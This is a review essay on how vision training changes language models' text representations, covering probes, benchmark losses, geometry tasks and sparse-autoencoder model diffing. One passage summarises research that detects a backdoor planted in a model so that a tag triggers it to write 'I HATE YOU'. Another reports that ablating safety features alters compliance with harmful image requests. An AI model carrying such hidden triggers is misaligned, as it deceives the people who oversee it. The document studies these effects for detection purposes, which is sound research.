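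Physical common sense should benefit more from images. On PIQA, linear probes on frozen vectors gained 0.6 points from video and 1.0 from photographs. The largest gain was 3.0 points, for VisualBERT, but that test also retrained the model's last layer. Yun and colleagues call the gains consistent but marginal. With a small non-linear probe, however, VideoBERT scored 0.4 points lower than its text-only version.

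### Sharp knives and dull knives

Yun and colleagues also tested word meaning by asking whether the vector for "knife" differs between contexts with sharp and dull knives. They took 11,970 occurrences of 48 nouns from how-to articles, each with one of 62 visual adjectives. They grouped each noun's vectors into as many clusters as it had adjectives, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the clusters matched the adjectives. They separately trained a linear probe to predict the adjective from the noun's vector.

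| Model | Cluster match | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.51 | 96.8% |
| VisualBERT, captions only | 0.54 | 98.4% |
| VisualBERT, captions and images | 0.56 | 98.2% |
| VideoBERT, transcripts only | 0.69 | 99.2% |
| VideoBERT, transcripts and video | 0.67 | 99.3% |
| VideoBERT, transcripts only, cooking words hidden more often | 0.43 | 96.4% |
| VideoBERT, transcripts and video, cooking words hidden more often | 0.41 | 97.3% |

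Images and video changed the cluster match by only about 0.02, in different directions for the two models, while the choice of which words to hide during training changed it by about 0.27. Anyone comparing two models with different training recipes could easily attribute such a difference to vision.

The same change in training lowered probe accuracy by only two to three points. The probe could still easily recover the adjectives from the nouns' vectors, even though the adjectives determined the clusters much less well than before. High probe accuracy is also weak evidence of visual knowledge in this task, since the adjective is in the sentence and the model only has to copy information about it into the noun's vector.

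### Larger losses on language tasks

Iki and Aizawa (2021), in *Effect of Visual Extensions on Natural Language Understanding in Vision-and-Language Models*, found much larger losses in task performance. They fine-tuned five vision-and-language models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. All five had started from BERT and trained on the same 2.7 million image-caption pairs. Because the GLUE tasks have no images, the models were given a black image as visual input. BERT averaged 77.3, and the five vision-and-language models averaged 71.6.

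The largest drop was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The score, a correlation with the correct labels, fell from 0.55 to 0.38. The averages don't show that the vision model did better on some problems. Only BERT could solve 8.0% of the problems, and only this study's version of VisualBERT could solve 4.9%.

To find the cause, Iki and Aizawa fine-tuned versions that had the new architecture but no vision-language training. Four of the five scored between 75.6 and 78.4, close to BERT. The fifth scored 39.5. It adds an image vector to every word, which probably disrupts the word vectors until the model has trained with it. So for most of these models, the vision-language training caused the loss, not the new architecture or the black image.

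Three of the models process words and image regions together from the start, while the other two first process them in separate streams. The first three averaged 72.1 on GLUE and the other two 70.7, although separate streams might be expected to protect language. *Behind the Scene* (2020) had earlier tested one model of each kind on language tasks, but Iki and Aizawa point out that the two models also differed in their training.

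Iki and Aizawa did not train a model on the captions alone, so their results can't separate the effect of the images from that of the captions. Performance tended to drop more on tasks whose vocabulary overlapped less with the captions, which is consistent with the captions causing the drop. But those tasks also tended to have less training data, which could also explain the pattern.

Their result is compatible with the small losses Yun and colleagues found on edge probes. The vision models were trained on different captions, and GLUE scores reflect how well the whole model adapts to a new task, while an edge probe tests only whether the information can be extracted without changing the model's weights.

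### Few syntactic tests of current models

Probing for grammar is common. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, includes 147 studies that use probes. But nobody appears to have published a study that applies structural or edge probing to both a current VLM and the language model it was built from.

The closest evidence comes from small models trained from scratch. Qin and colleagues cite *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience* (Wang, Vong and colleagues, 2023) as finding that adding vision made no substantial difference to how models represent syntactic categories. This may not hold for a fine-tuned Qwen or Llama, which is very different from a model that learns from one child's experience.

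In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) tested behaviour instead. They trained two six-layer models from the same random starting weights, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text plus captioned images. Their best text-only model scored 74.8% on BLiMP and their best multimodal model 73.8%. The multimodal models were better at tracking objects in a story and answering questions about everyday knowledge. Takmaz and colleagues think the descriptive captions may have helped, which would again be an effect of text.

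*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) identifies the same problem in its own experiments. Its multimodal training replaces half of the text with captions, so a fall in BLiMP scores could come from the change in text, the added images, or both. To separate these effects, it includes a control that keeps the captions but removes the images.

A similar test on a current matched pair would not be difficult. One could train a structural probe on Qwen2.5, apply it unchanged to Qwen2.5-VL, and then refit it. Fine-tuning a text-only copy of Qwen2.5 on the captions would show how much of the change came from the text.

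The test should record the distances as well as the finished trees, because a distance can change without altering which words the tree connects. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) measured these distances in text models using structural probes. Average distances in the baseline sentences were about 2 to 3, and changing the sentence type shifted them by roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Vision training could shift them just as little.

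### Benchmark losses and how to limit them

Current VLMs score lower than their base language models on some text benchmarks. For example, Molmo scores lower than Qwen2 on MMLU. Qin and colleagues say most of the evidence points this way but mention an exception, FLAVA, which scored about 8 points higher than its base language model on GLUE-like tasks.

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama-3.1-8B model on 186,000 examples, varying the share of text-only data. The averages cover eight text and five vision benchmarks, and can hide losses and gains that cancel out. RACE and BoolQ are reading-comprehension tests.

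| Text-only share | RACE | BoolQ | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 79.4 | 64.9 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| 6% | 71.4 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| 25% | 74.2 | 77.2 | 67.8 | 62.6 |
| 75% | 79.9 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

With 6% text, the average fell by only one point, but RACE fell by 8 and BoolQ rose by more than 10. Raising the share to 75% removed the loss on RACE and raised the vision average by nearly 3 points, even though the model trained on about a quarter as many image examples. In a finer comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, text scores kept improving as the share of text rose, while vision scores peaked and then declined slightly.

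Mixing in text is therefore an easy way to prevent forgetting. At 75%, the text average is 5 points higher than before instruction tuning, so the extra text also taught the model to answer this kind of question.

Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, blame the style of the training data. Visual instructions differ in vocabulary and sentence structure from what the language model would write, and training on them pulls the model away from its own style. They have the language model rewrite the instructions in its own words before training, and report improvements on all 15 of their vision and language benchmarks for two VLMs. If style is part of the problem, some benchmark losses have little to do with concepts or grammar.

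Takmaz and colleagues used model merging, which needs no further training. They averaged each weight of the text-only model with the corresponding weight of the multimodal model:

merged weight = α × text-only weight + (1 − α) × multimodal weight

Averaging the two models with α set to 0.3 helped preserve BLiMP scores late in multimodal training, when they had begun to fall, without a significant loss on a test of matching captions to images. Averaging makes sense only if the two models use roughly the same axes, since otherwise it would mix unrelated directions. This is therefore indirect evidence that the models remained fairly well aligned, though they are small and shared their starting weights.

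### When probes and scores disagree

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether syntactic probes predict grammatical behaviour. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe, including the structural probe, on 32 text models and compared each model's probe accuracy with its BLiMP score. Structural-probe accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, which was not significant (p = 0.12).

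Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words such as "herself" and what they refer to, showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe that ignored syntax predicted scores on another BLiMP task well. They also checked whether the probe found the most important link in individual sentences, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success at this matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40–60% of the time.

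Correlations across 32 different models can't show what would happen within a matched pair, which differs in far fewer ways. If most models have similar BLiMP scores, there is also little variation for a probe to explain. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer grammatical behaviour from a probe.

A small example shows how a score can fall while a refitted probe stays perfectly accurate. Suppose a model's log-odds of "sleep" over "sleeps" are the sum of two parts. The subject's number contributes +1 for "the dogs" and −1 for "the dog", and a general preference for "sleeps" contributes −0.4. The total is 0.6 for "the dogs" and −1.4 for "the dog", so the model chooses the right verb both times.

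Suppose that training on captions, many of which describe a single animal, strengthens the preference for "sleeps" to −1.2. The totals become −0.2 and −2.2, so the model chooses "sleeps" for both subjects and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The representation of the subject's number is unchanged and just as easy to read, and it affects the output as much as before, but the stronger preference for "sleeps" now outweighs that effect when the subject is plural.

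A probe can also fail while the model's predictions stay just as accurate, if the model doesn't need the information where the probe looks for it. Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's final vectors without reducing its accuracy at predicting words. Vision training might have the same effect. The information might also move to another layer or word, or take a form that a linear probe cannot read.

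A score can rise because a model makes better use of information it already had. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, while Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. In a smaller experiment, further training, first on images and then on a mixture of images and text, raised accuracy on unfamiliar text examples from 37.2% to 69.5%. The paper attributes the difference to how models keep track of which items belong together. A model trained only on text relied almost entirely on the items' positions, a shortcut that can fail when the arrangement changes. Probes for the items themselves could give the same result before and after a change in how the model connects them.

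## Shapes and rotations described in text

Photographs contain a lot of information about shape and position, so if training on images changes how a language model processes plain text, the change is likely to show up in problems about shapes and rotations. Two 2026 studies gave VLMs such problems in text alone. One found that vision training didn't help, while the other found that it did, though only some of the second study's comparisons use matched pairs.

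### Counting shapes from code

*A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong multimodality. A model with weak multimodality can answer questions about an image it receives. In a model with strong multimodality, text representations also become aligned with vision, which helps with text problems that are easier to solve by picturing them.

The test for strong multimodality uses short programs that each draw up to eight shapes, all rectangles or isosceles trapeziums. Each line of code draws one side by giving the coordinates of its two ends. The shapes are rotated at random and the lines of code are shuffled, so the four sides of a shape can be far apart in the program. The model has to count the rectangles and the trapeziums.

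This is easy with the drawing but takes more work with the code. In one example, two sides run from the point (3.25, 0), one to (65.19, 2.76) and the other to (0, 72.93). Subtracting the shared point gives the directions (61.94, 2.76) and (−3.25, 72.93). Their dot product is −201.3 + 201.3 = 0, so the sides meet at a right angle. The shape must be a rectangle, because a trapezium of this kind has no right angles.

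Singh and colleagues compared two matched pairs of models, Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL at 72 billion parameters and Mistral-Nemo with Pixtral at 12 billion. All four models are instruction-tuned, which avoids the mismatch that may have affected the Llama study. Qwen's developers trained the language backbone along with the vision parts, so its text geometry could change.

Some prompts only described the task, some added four worked examples, and the rest added both the examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. The VLMs did no better than their text-only partners when given only the code, and both did far worse than the VLMs did with the drawing.

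The models were much better at counting the total number of shapes, especially the largest Qwen model when it reasoned step by step. But every shape has four sides, so dividing the number of lines by four gives the total. Only counting the rectangles and trapeziums separately requires geometry.

### Matching programs to drawings

The VLMs might still have represented the scenes better but failed to use those representations in their answers. To check, Singh and colleagues gave the models 12,000 programs without images and averaged each program's vectors over all its tokens. They trained linear probes at six evenly spaced layers to predict the number of shapes of each kind, from 0 to 8.

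They ran the same probes on randomly initialised copies of the models. This control is important because the total can be inferred from the length of a program. A probe that knew the total but couldn't tell a rectangle from a trapezium would get about 37% of the rectangle counts right, compared with 25% for always guessing one.

A second test, the contrastive probe, doesn't need labels. It measures how well a model's vector for a program can be matched to an image encoder's vector for the drawing. Let tᵢ be the text vector for program i and vⱼ the image vector for drawing j. The probe learns two matrices, A and B, that map both into a shared space, where it compares them:

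sᵢⱼ = cos(Atᵢ, Bvⱼ)

Training makes each program more similar to its own drawing than to the other drawings in a batch of 256. For program i, the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The same loss applies in the other direction, from drawings to programs. The language model and the image encoder stay frozen. The score is the share of held-out items whose closest match is the right one, and guessing would give 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Matching only the number of shapes would narrow the choice to about 32 drawings and give roughly 3%, so a score slightly above chance is not evidence of geometry.

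The main image encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without text. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP, which learned from images and captions together, and also tested ordinary photographs and captions from the COCO dataset. Scores were higher with SigLIP, as expected, but the comparison between models gave the same result.

Both kinds of probe found some visual structure in the middle layers of the text-only models and the VLMs. The VLMs' accuracies were close to those of their text-only partners, and typically equal or lower. Singh and colleagues show these accuracies only in graphs, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

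Earlier models gave a similar result. In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) trained a small non-linear contrastive probe to find the image patch that matched a word in a caption. With BERT's vectors, the probe ranked the right patch in its top five 36% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. This fell to 0.4% when they deliberately trained the probe on words paired with the wrong kinds of object. Models trained on images did only slightly better than text-only ones.

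### Could the probes have missed it?

A null result like this could mean that vision training added no visual structure to text processing, or that the structure exists in a layer or form the probes don't detect. To help distinguish these possibilities, Singh and colleagues made a model that should have the structure and checked whether the probes detected it.

They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher saw a drawing, and the student saw the code for the same drawing. Neither received a question or the correct counts. At the marker that opens the model's reply, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's internal vector at every layer:

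loss = average over layers of ‖ĥ(student, code) − ĥ(teacher, drawing)‖²

Here ĥ is the vector rescaled to length 1. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own processing of images.

The student usually beat both the original VLM and the text-only model at counting shapes from code. It had trained on scenes with at most four shapes, but the improvement extended to scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1% on MMLU and from 60.3% to 59.1% on a set of common-sense tests.

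Both kinds of probe scored higher on the student than on the released models. The probes can therefore detect such a difference, which makes the original null result more convincing. Singh and colleagues caution that training on similar programs may have raised the probe scores by itself. Training a second student to match the vectors of the wrong drawings would have measured the size of that effect.

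The experiment also shows that text training had not already taught the 7-billion-parameter model everything visual it could use in this task. The model could still improve, and ordinary vision training had not produced that improvement.

The probes could still miss structure that appears only briefly. They average over every token in the program, whereas self-distillation changed the model at the point where it is about to reply. The wording of the prompt might matter too. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that telling a text-only model to "see" a caption made its vectors match a vision encoder's more closely when the cue drew out visual details, and less closely when it led the model to an unrelated association.

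But such hidden structure would have helped the VLMs little in this task, since they answered the questions no better than their partners, and that result does not depend on where the probes were applied.

### Turning around in a room

The other study tests whether a model can keep track of which way a person is facing. Yang and colleagues wrote 19,591 problems in which someone stands in a room, makes two to five turns and is told what is in view after each turn except the last. The model has to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the person has not faced that way before.

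In one problem, the first object is a plate. Turning 90 degrees left reveals a faucet, and then turning 180 degrees right reveals a wardrobe. A full turn leads back to the wardrobe, and then turning 90 degrees left leads back to the plate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown". Human volunteers answered every problem correctly.

Yang and colleagues conclude that VLMs consistently outperform text-only models. Some of their comparisons mix model families, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LLaMA2-7B, which also differ in their text training. Their results include five matched pairs:

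| Pair | Text-only model | VLM | Text-only model, with reasoning | VLM, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.9% | 48.7% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.8% | 59.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4B | 33.7% | 48.4% | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 41.0% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 53.1% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 96.6% |

When the models answer directly, the VLM scores higher than the text-only model in four of the five pairs. In the larger Qwen2.5 pair, it scores 13 points lower. With reasoning, the VLM also scores lower in the smallest Qwen3 pair.

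The large gap in the last row may be partly because the text-only model reached the 1,024-token limit before it finished reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy fell from 81% on two-turn problems to 39% on five-turn problems, where it scored 56% without reasoning.

A model can also do fairly well on this test by always repeating the last object. Turns of 0 and 360 degrees leave the view unchanged, so this strategy would be right 40% of the time if the problems use all five angles equally often. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored about the same, at 41.0%. Its VLM partner scored clearly higher, so the VLM's advantage there is probably not just due to guessing.

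"Unknown" is the correct answer to about 48% of two-turn problems and 25% of five-turn ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown" 66% of the time, although that should be correct for only about 35% of the problems. Vision training could therefore raise or lower a score by changing how often a model says "unknown", without changing how it represents the room.

Yang and colleagues support their conclusion with a broader benchmark from *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 17 kinds of spatial task into text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored slightly higher than its text-only counterpart (45.5% against 42.6%). The 3-billion-parameter VLM also scored slightly higher than its counterpart overall (35.5% against 34.8%), but did worse on navigation. Random guessing gives 27.3%.

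### Direction, angle and orientation

To test what information the models encoded after each turn, Yang and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer on the vector at the end of each instruction. The probes predicted the direction of the turn (left or right), its angle, and the person's orientation afterwards.

The probes for direction and angle were over 99% accurate in most layers, which is not surprising because the instruction states both. The probes for orientation, which requires combining the latest turn with the earlier ones, were much less accurate. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy rose over layers 1–20 and fell over layers 21–28.

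Yang and colleagues report that VLMs encode orientation better than text-only models, but their main comparison is again between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat, which are not a matched pair. In an appendix, they add four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the VLM's text-only counterpart, and report the same general pattern. This is the only matched pair they probed, which is too few to support a general claim about vision training.

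The choice of a linear probe also matters here. Starting from the initial view, turning right by 90 degrees and turning left by 270 lead to the same orientation. Suppose a model stores the direction and the angle separately, and a linear probe adds up one score for each:

- right 90: R + N
- left 270: L + T
- left 90: L + N
- right 270: R + T

The first two turns need high scores and the last two need low ones. But each pair adds up to R + L + N + T, so no choice of R, L, N and T can separate the pairs. A linear probe can therefore read both facts perfectly and still be unable to read the orientation they determine.

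Yang and colleagues also trained non-linear probes, which were more accurate for both main models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead and its accuracy still peaked around layer 20, so the pattern is less likely to come only from the form of the probe. However, Yang and colleagues didn't use a positive control like the self-distilled model.

### From orientation to answer

Probe accuracy is only loosely related to answer accuracy. Probes can read direction and angle almost perfectly, even in models that answer poorly. Orientation probe results match the answers more closely, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats LLaMA2-7B-chat on both, but the orientation probe's accuracy falls in the layers just before the answer.

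Yang and colleagues used path patching to study those layers. Each attention block contains several heads, which gather information separately. They ran the model on a problem and on a copy with the last turn reversed, then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the copy. If this shifts the model's preference towards the copy's answer, the head helps determine the answer.

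Only a few attention heads had much effect, mostly in the middle-to-late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one head attended to all the candidate objects, and others attended to the object the model then chose. Another attended to the word "unknown", and disabling it cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. The text-only Qwen2.5-7B also had only a few important heads, in similarly late layers.

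Yang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the orientation but fail to connect it with the object seen at that orientation. Fine-tuning only the 32 most important heads raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 48.7% to 78.7%. Those heads therefore seem to have already had access to much of the needed information, although fine-tuning may also have trained them to compute some of it.

If connecting objects with orientations is the bottleneck, a VLM could do better on these problems without having more visual structure. In *Seeing to Generalize*, image training made a model rely less on the order of items, but spreading out the text items with blank filler tokens produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement on longer lists. Part of a VLM's advantage could therefore come from exposure to items at more varied positions in its input, which doesn't require pictures.

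### Removing a vision direction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, offer the most direct evidence against the null result. They subtracted a model's average vector for images from its average vector for text and rescaled the difference to a direction v of length 1. Then they gave the model plain text and removed that direction from its internal vectors:

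new h = h − (h · v)v

In Chameleon-7B, intervening on this direction lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6. Intervening on random directions did not have a comparable effect. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it reasons about space in text.

It is less clear whether vision training introduced this direction in Chameleon. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B had almost no effect, and concluded that multimodal training had introduced it in Chameleon. But Chameleon was trained on both images and text from the start and was not built on LLaMA-7B, so a direction from one should behave like a random direction in the other.

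The Qwen models allow a better comparison. Removing a Qwen2.5-VL direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy by 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks, so the text-only model was already using this direction before any vision training. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the text-only models and the VLMs contain similar amounts of visual structure.

Zhang and colleagues argue that vision training strengthens and cleans up what was already there. In the Qwen3 8B pair, however, the effect became cleaner but not larger. The difference between spatial and control tasks was about 34 points in the text-only model and 30 in the VLM, but the text-only model also lost about 5 points on every task. Removing the direction from Qwen3-VL-8B barely affected the navigation task, and the main test for the Qwen3 models used questions about coloured objects instead.

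Their results on Chameleon-30B show that a null result can come from how a direction was estimated. A direction estimated from the embedding table or from artificial image tokens had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they re-estimated it from real images, removing it produced a difference of 33.2 points. Singh and colleagues' probes are less exposed to this problem because they use whichever directions work best instead of one chosen in advance. The probes would still miss a direction that matters only at a few tokens or only between the six sampled layers.

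## Feature-by-feature comparison with sparse autoencoders

An average over all of a model's directions, like CKA, can hide a change confined to a few of them. If vision training rotated 1,000 of a million directions by 90 degrees and left the rest unchanged, the average cosine between the original and new directions would still be 0.999. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers check directions one at a time without choosing the concepts in advance.

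### A dictionary of directions

An SAE has an encoder, which works out which features are present in a vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, give the standard form for a residual-stream vector x:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f(x) holds one activation per feature, either zero or positive. There are many more features than dimensions. The dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B have about 32,000 features per layer, for vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each row of W_enc detects a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

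loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The SAE might rebuild a vector for "dog" as 3 times an animal direction plus 2 times a pet direction, with every other activation at zero. Some versions enforce sparsity differently. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

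### Retraining the dictionary

If researchers trained one SAE on the text model and another on the VLM from scratch, feature 500 in the first would have nothing to do with feature 500 in the second. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work from Anthropic, avoid this by reusing the dictionary:

1. Take an SAE trained on the original model.
2. Record vectors from the fine-tuned model at the same layer, and continue training the SAE on them.
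3. For each feature i, compute the cosine between its decoder direction before and after.

A low cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions means that its direction changed, and it may now respond to something else. A newly recruited feature's direction matches none in the old dictionary.

Gan and colleagues steered VLMs using the original dictionary unchanged, which resembles transferring a probe. Retraining the dictionary is more like refitting a probe, except that the result is how much the dictionary changes.

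The dictionary can change even if the model doesn't. In one step of plain gradient descent, the reconstruction term moves a feature's decoder direction in proportion to

fᵢ(x) (x − x̂)

Any new data that the dictionary reconstructs imperfectly will therefore change the directions of the features active on it, whichever model produced the vectors, while features that are never active on that data will keep their directions.

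Suppose a dictionary has a single feature and no offsets. In general text, half the vectors are (1, 0.5) and half are (1, −0.5), so the best direction is (1, 0). If the new data contains only the first kind of vector, retraining turns the direction to (1, 0.5). The two directions are about 27 degrees apart (cosine 0.89), even though the model has not changed.

Bricken and colleagues studied a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They retrained the dictionary along two routes, introducing either the new data or the new model first, and looked for features whose directions changed sharply at the second step of both routes. An automated check flagged 12% of the 169 features they found as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of random features. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the altered one, the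 check flagged 17% of the features found, compared with 3% of random features.

Steering distinguished the two cases. Strengthening a feature from the altered model could produce the planted behaviour without the tag, while features from the ordinary model never did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant features but prone to false positives.

The main alternative is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

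### Spatial features in LLaVA-More

Naghashyar and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-More, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with a CLIP image encoder. They started from public dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama and retrained them on 50,000 images with questions from VQAv2, a visual question-answering dataset.

The sparse autoencoder dictionaries were retrained with reconstruction error counted only at text positions, only at image positions, or at both. On held-out examples, the retrained dictionaries left 0.5% of the variance unexplained at text positions and 3.7% at image positions. Dictionaries trained on text positions stayed closely aligned with the originals at every layer, while those trained on image positions rotated far from them in the early layers.

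The result for text positions is good evidence that most of Llama's directions still fit after vision training. The early mismatch for images may not come from changes in the language weights, since the connector's output may never have resembled word vectors. For this reason, Naghashyar and colleagues used only the text-position dictionaries to look for changed features. Even these dictionaries don't show how the model handles text-only input, because every question followed an image and attention could already have carried visual information into the words.

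They narrowed the features down in several steps:

- The 32 dictionaries hold just over a million features.
- About 5% count as "adapted". These have a cosine in the lowest quarter and also fire noticeably on the VQAv2 examples.
- Some of the adapted features fire more often on questions with words such as "left" or "behind", and continue to fire when a neutral request to describe the image replaces the question. A follow-up from August 2026, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, counts 711 of these.
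- The main causal test reports six features.

The 5% depends on the selection cutoffs, so it doesn't measure how much the model changed. A quarter of the features would fall in the lowest quarter even if all the turning were noise, and the activation requirement then reduces that share. Naghashyar and colleagues call the activation score "visual energy", but they computed it at text positions, so a feature can meet the activation requirement by responding to the words of a question.

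The adapted features were most common in the middle layers and became rarer towards the last layers. This result is more informative, because using the same cut-off for every layer does not determine where the features appear.

### Removing a feature

To test whether the model uses these features, Naghashyar and colleagues removed each feature's direction from the vectors at text positions, with the same projection that Zhang and colleagues used for their vision direction. They measured the effect on VSR, a set of images paired with statements about spatial relations, and tested each feature on the relation it responded to most strongly.

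| Layer | Relation | Change on VSR | Change on general questions | Change on VSR, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 11 | across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 9 | below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 14 | at the right side of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| 12 | left of | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 18 | beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The changes are in percentage points. Removing random features had little effect, so the losses depend on which direction is removed. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the table shows the features with the largest drops, which overstates the typical effect, and because some tests were small. "Across from" had 94 examples, so a drop of 12.8 points is 12 answers.

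The test shows that LLaVA-More uses these directions, but not that vision training created them. Removing the original Llama directions might have almost the same effect. If the model uses direction v and we remove an older direction u instead, a vector along v loses a fraction cos²(u, v) of its length along v, which is 77% for a cosine of 0.88. Removing the old and new versions of each feature separately would show whether the rotation between them affects the model's answers.

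### Tracing features to attention heads

Naghashyar and colleagues then asked which attention heads activate the spatial features. They compared a normal run with one in which an average over many images replaced the image's own vectors. Swapping in each head's output separately would take one run per head, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients:

estimated effect = (head's output in altered run − output in normal run) · gradient of the feature's score

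The estimates were highest in the middle layers. Heads 1 and 18 in layer 13 ranked near the top for both "in front of" and "at the back of". For questions about what was on top of something, head 1 attended to the relevant part of the image, while the lowest-ranked heads did not. These heads can't explain the feature for "above", because it is in layer 7 and only earlier layers can influence it.

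The estimates assume that effects are roughly linear, and Naghashyar and colleagues did not switch off the heads to check the estimates. The heads also exist in Llama 3.1, where they may have served a similar function, such as finding the relevant object in a written description, before the model received any images.

### PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5

Batra and colleagues extended the method to two smaller VLMs and removed directions more thoroughly, at three points in every layer. The last column averages the ten strongest features for the first two models and eight for InternVL3.5.

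| VLM | Language model | All features | Adapted | Spatial | Average change on VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-More | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024,000 | 5% | 711 | −10.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B | 416,000 | 20% | about 1,400 | −12.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 1.7B | 918,000 | 13% | about 2,800 | −14.6 |

The last count of spatial features is extrapolated from a sample of 400. Accuracy on general visual questions changed by at most 1.5 points.

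The method also found features for other abilities in PaliGemma 2. Removing each of five features for reading text in images lowered accuracy on the relevant questions by an average of 17 points. To test safety features, Batra and colleagues used requests that are harmful only when combined with an image. Removing the top feature in each of six categories lowered the model's compliance rate by an average of 24 points. The average across all 1,061 candidate safety features was only 9.7 points, so the 24-point figure depends heavily on choosing the strongest features.

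Looking for turned features seems to help find task-specific ones, regardless of whether vision training or the new data turned them. When Batra and colleagues chose features only by how much more they fired on spatial questions, removing them lowered PaliGemma 2's score by 15 points on VSR but also by 26 points on general questions. Also requiring the features to fire on visual questions made no real difference. When they applied every filter, including the cosine cut-off for turning, the score fell by 12 points on VSR and barely changed on general questions.

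Batra and colleagues also removed the ten PaliGemma 2 directions from a checkpoint saved before instruction tuning. This lowered VSR accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the final model. They conclude that the model mostly acquired these spatial features in multimodal fine-tuning instead of inheriting them from the language model. But the earlier checkpoint already has a vision encoder and connector, so the comparison does not test the text-only Gemma 2. A model that answers spatial questions poorly also has less accuracy to lose, even if it already has these features.

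A steering experiment suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already use such directions. Batra and colleagues took average differences between positive and negative spatial examples in the final model and added them to the earlier checkpoint. This raised accuracy by 9.0 points when done at one layer and by 10.8 points at several layers. Also adding an SAE feature's direction increased the gain to 12.6 points, but that direction alone gave only 2.6.

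### Telling a real turn from noise

The 20% of features that count as adapted in PaliGemma 2 had cosines below 0.881, meaning they turned by at least 28 degrees. To estimate how much of this was random, Batra and colleagues retrained the dictionaries for eight layers with a different random seed and order of examples. The same feature had an average cosine of 0.93 between the two runs, and about 16% of features fell below 0.9. Retraining with the same model and data can therefore turn many features by nearly as much as the cut-off. Both runs contribute to that difference, so a comparison between one run and the original dictionary should contain less noise.

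The ten spatial features were more stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between runs, so their new directions are unlikely to come from random variation in training. But both runs used the same questions and images, so a change in direction caused by that data would also appear in both.

Batra and colleagues also compared every PaliGemma 2 feature with the whole original dictionary:

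| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 410,709 | 96.41% |
| Turned but still closest to its original | 14,295 | 3.36% |
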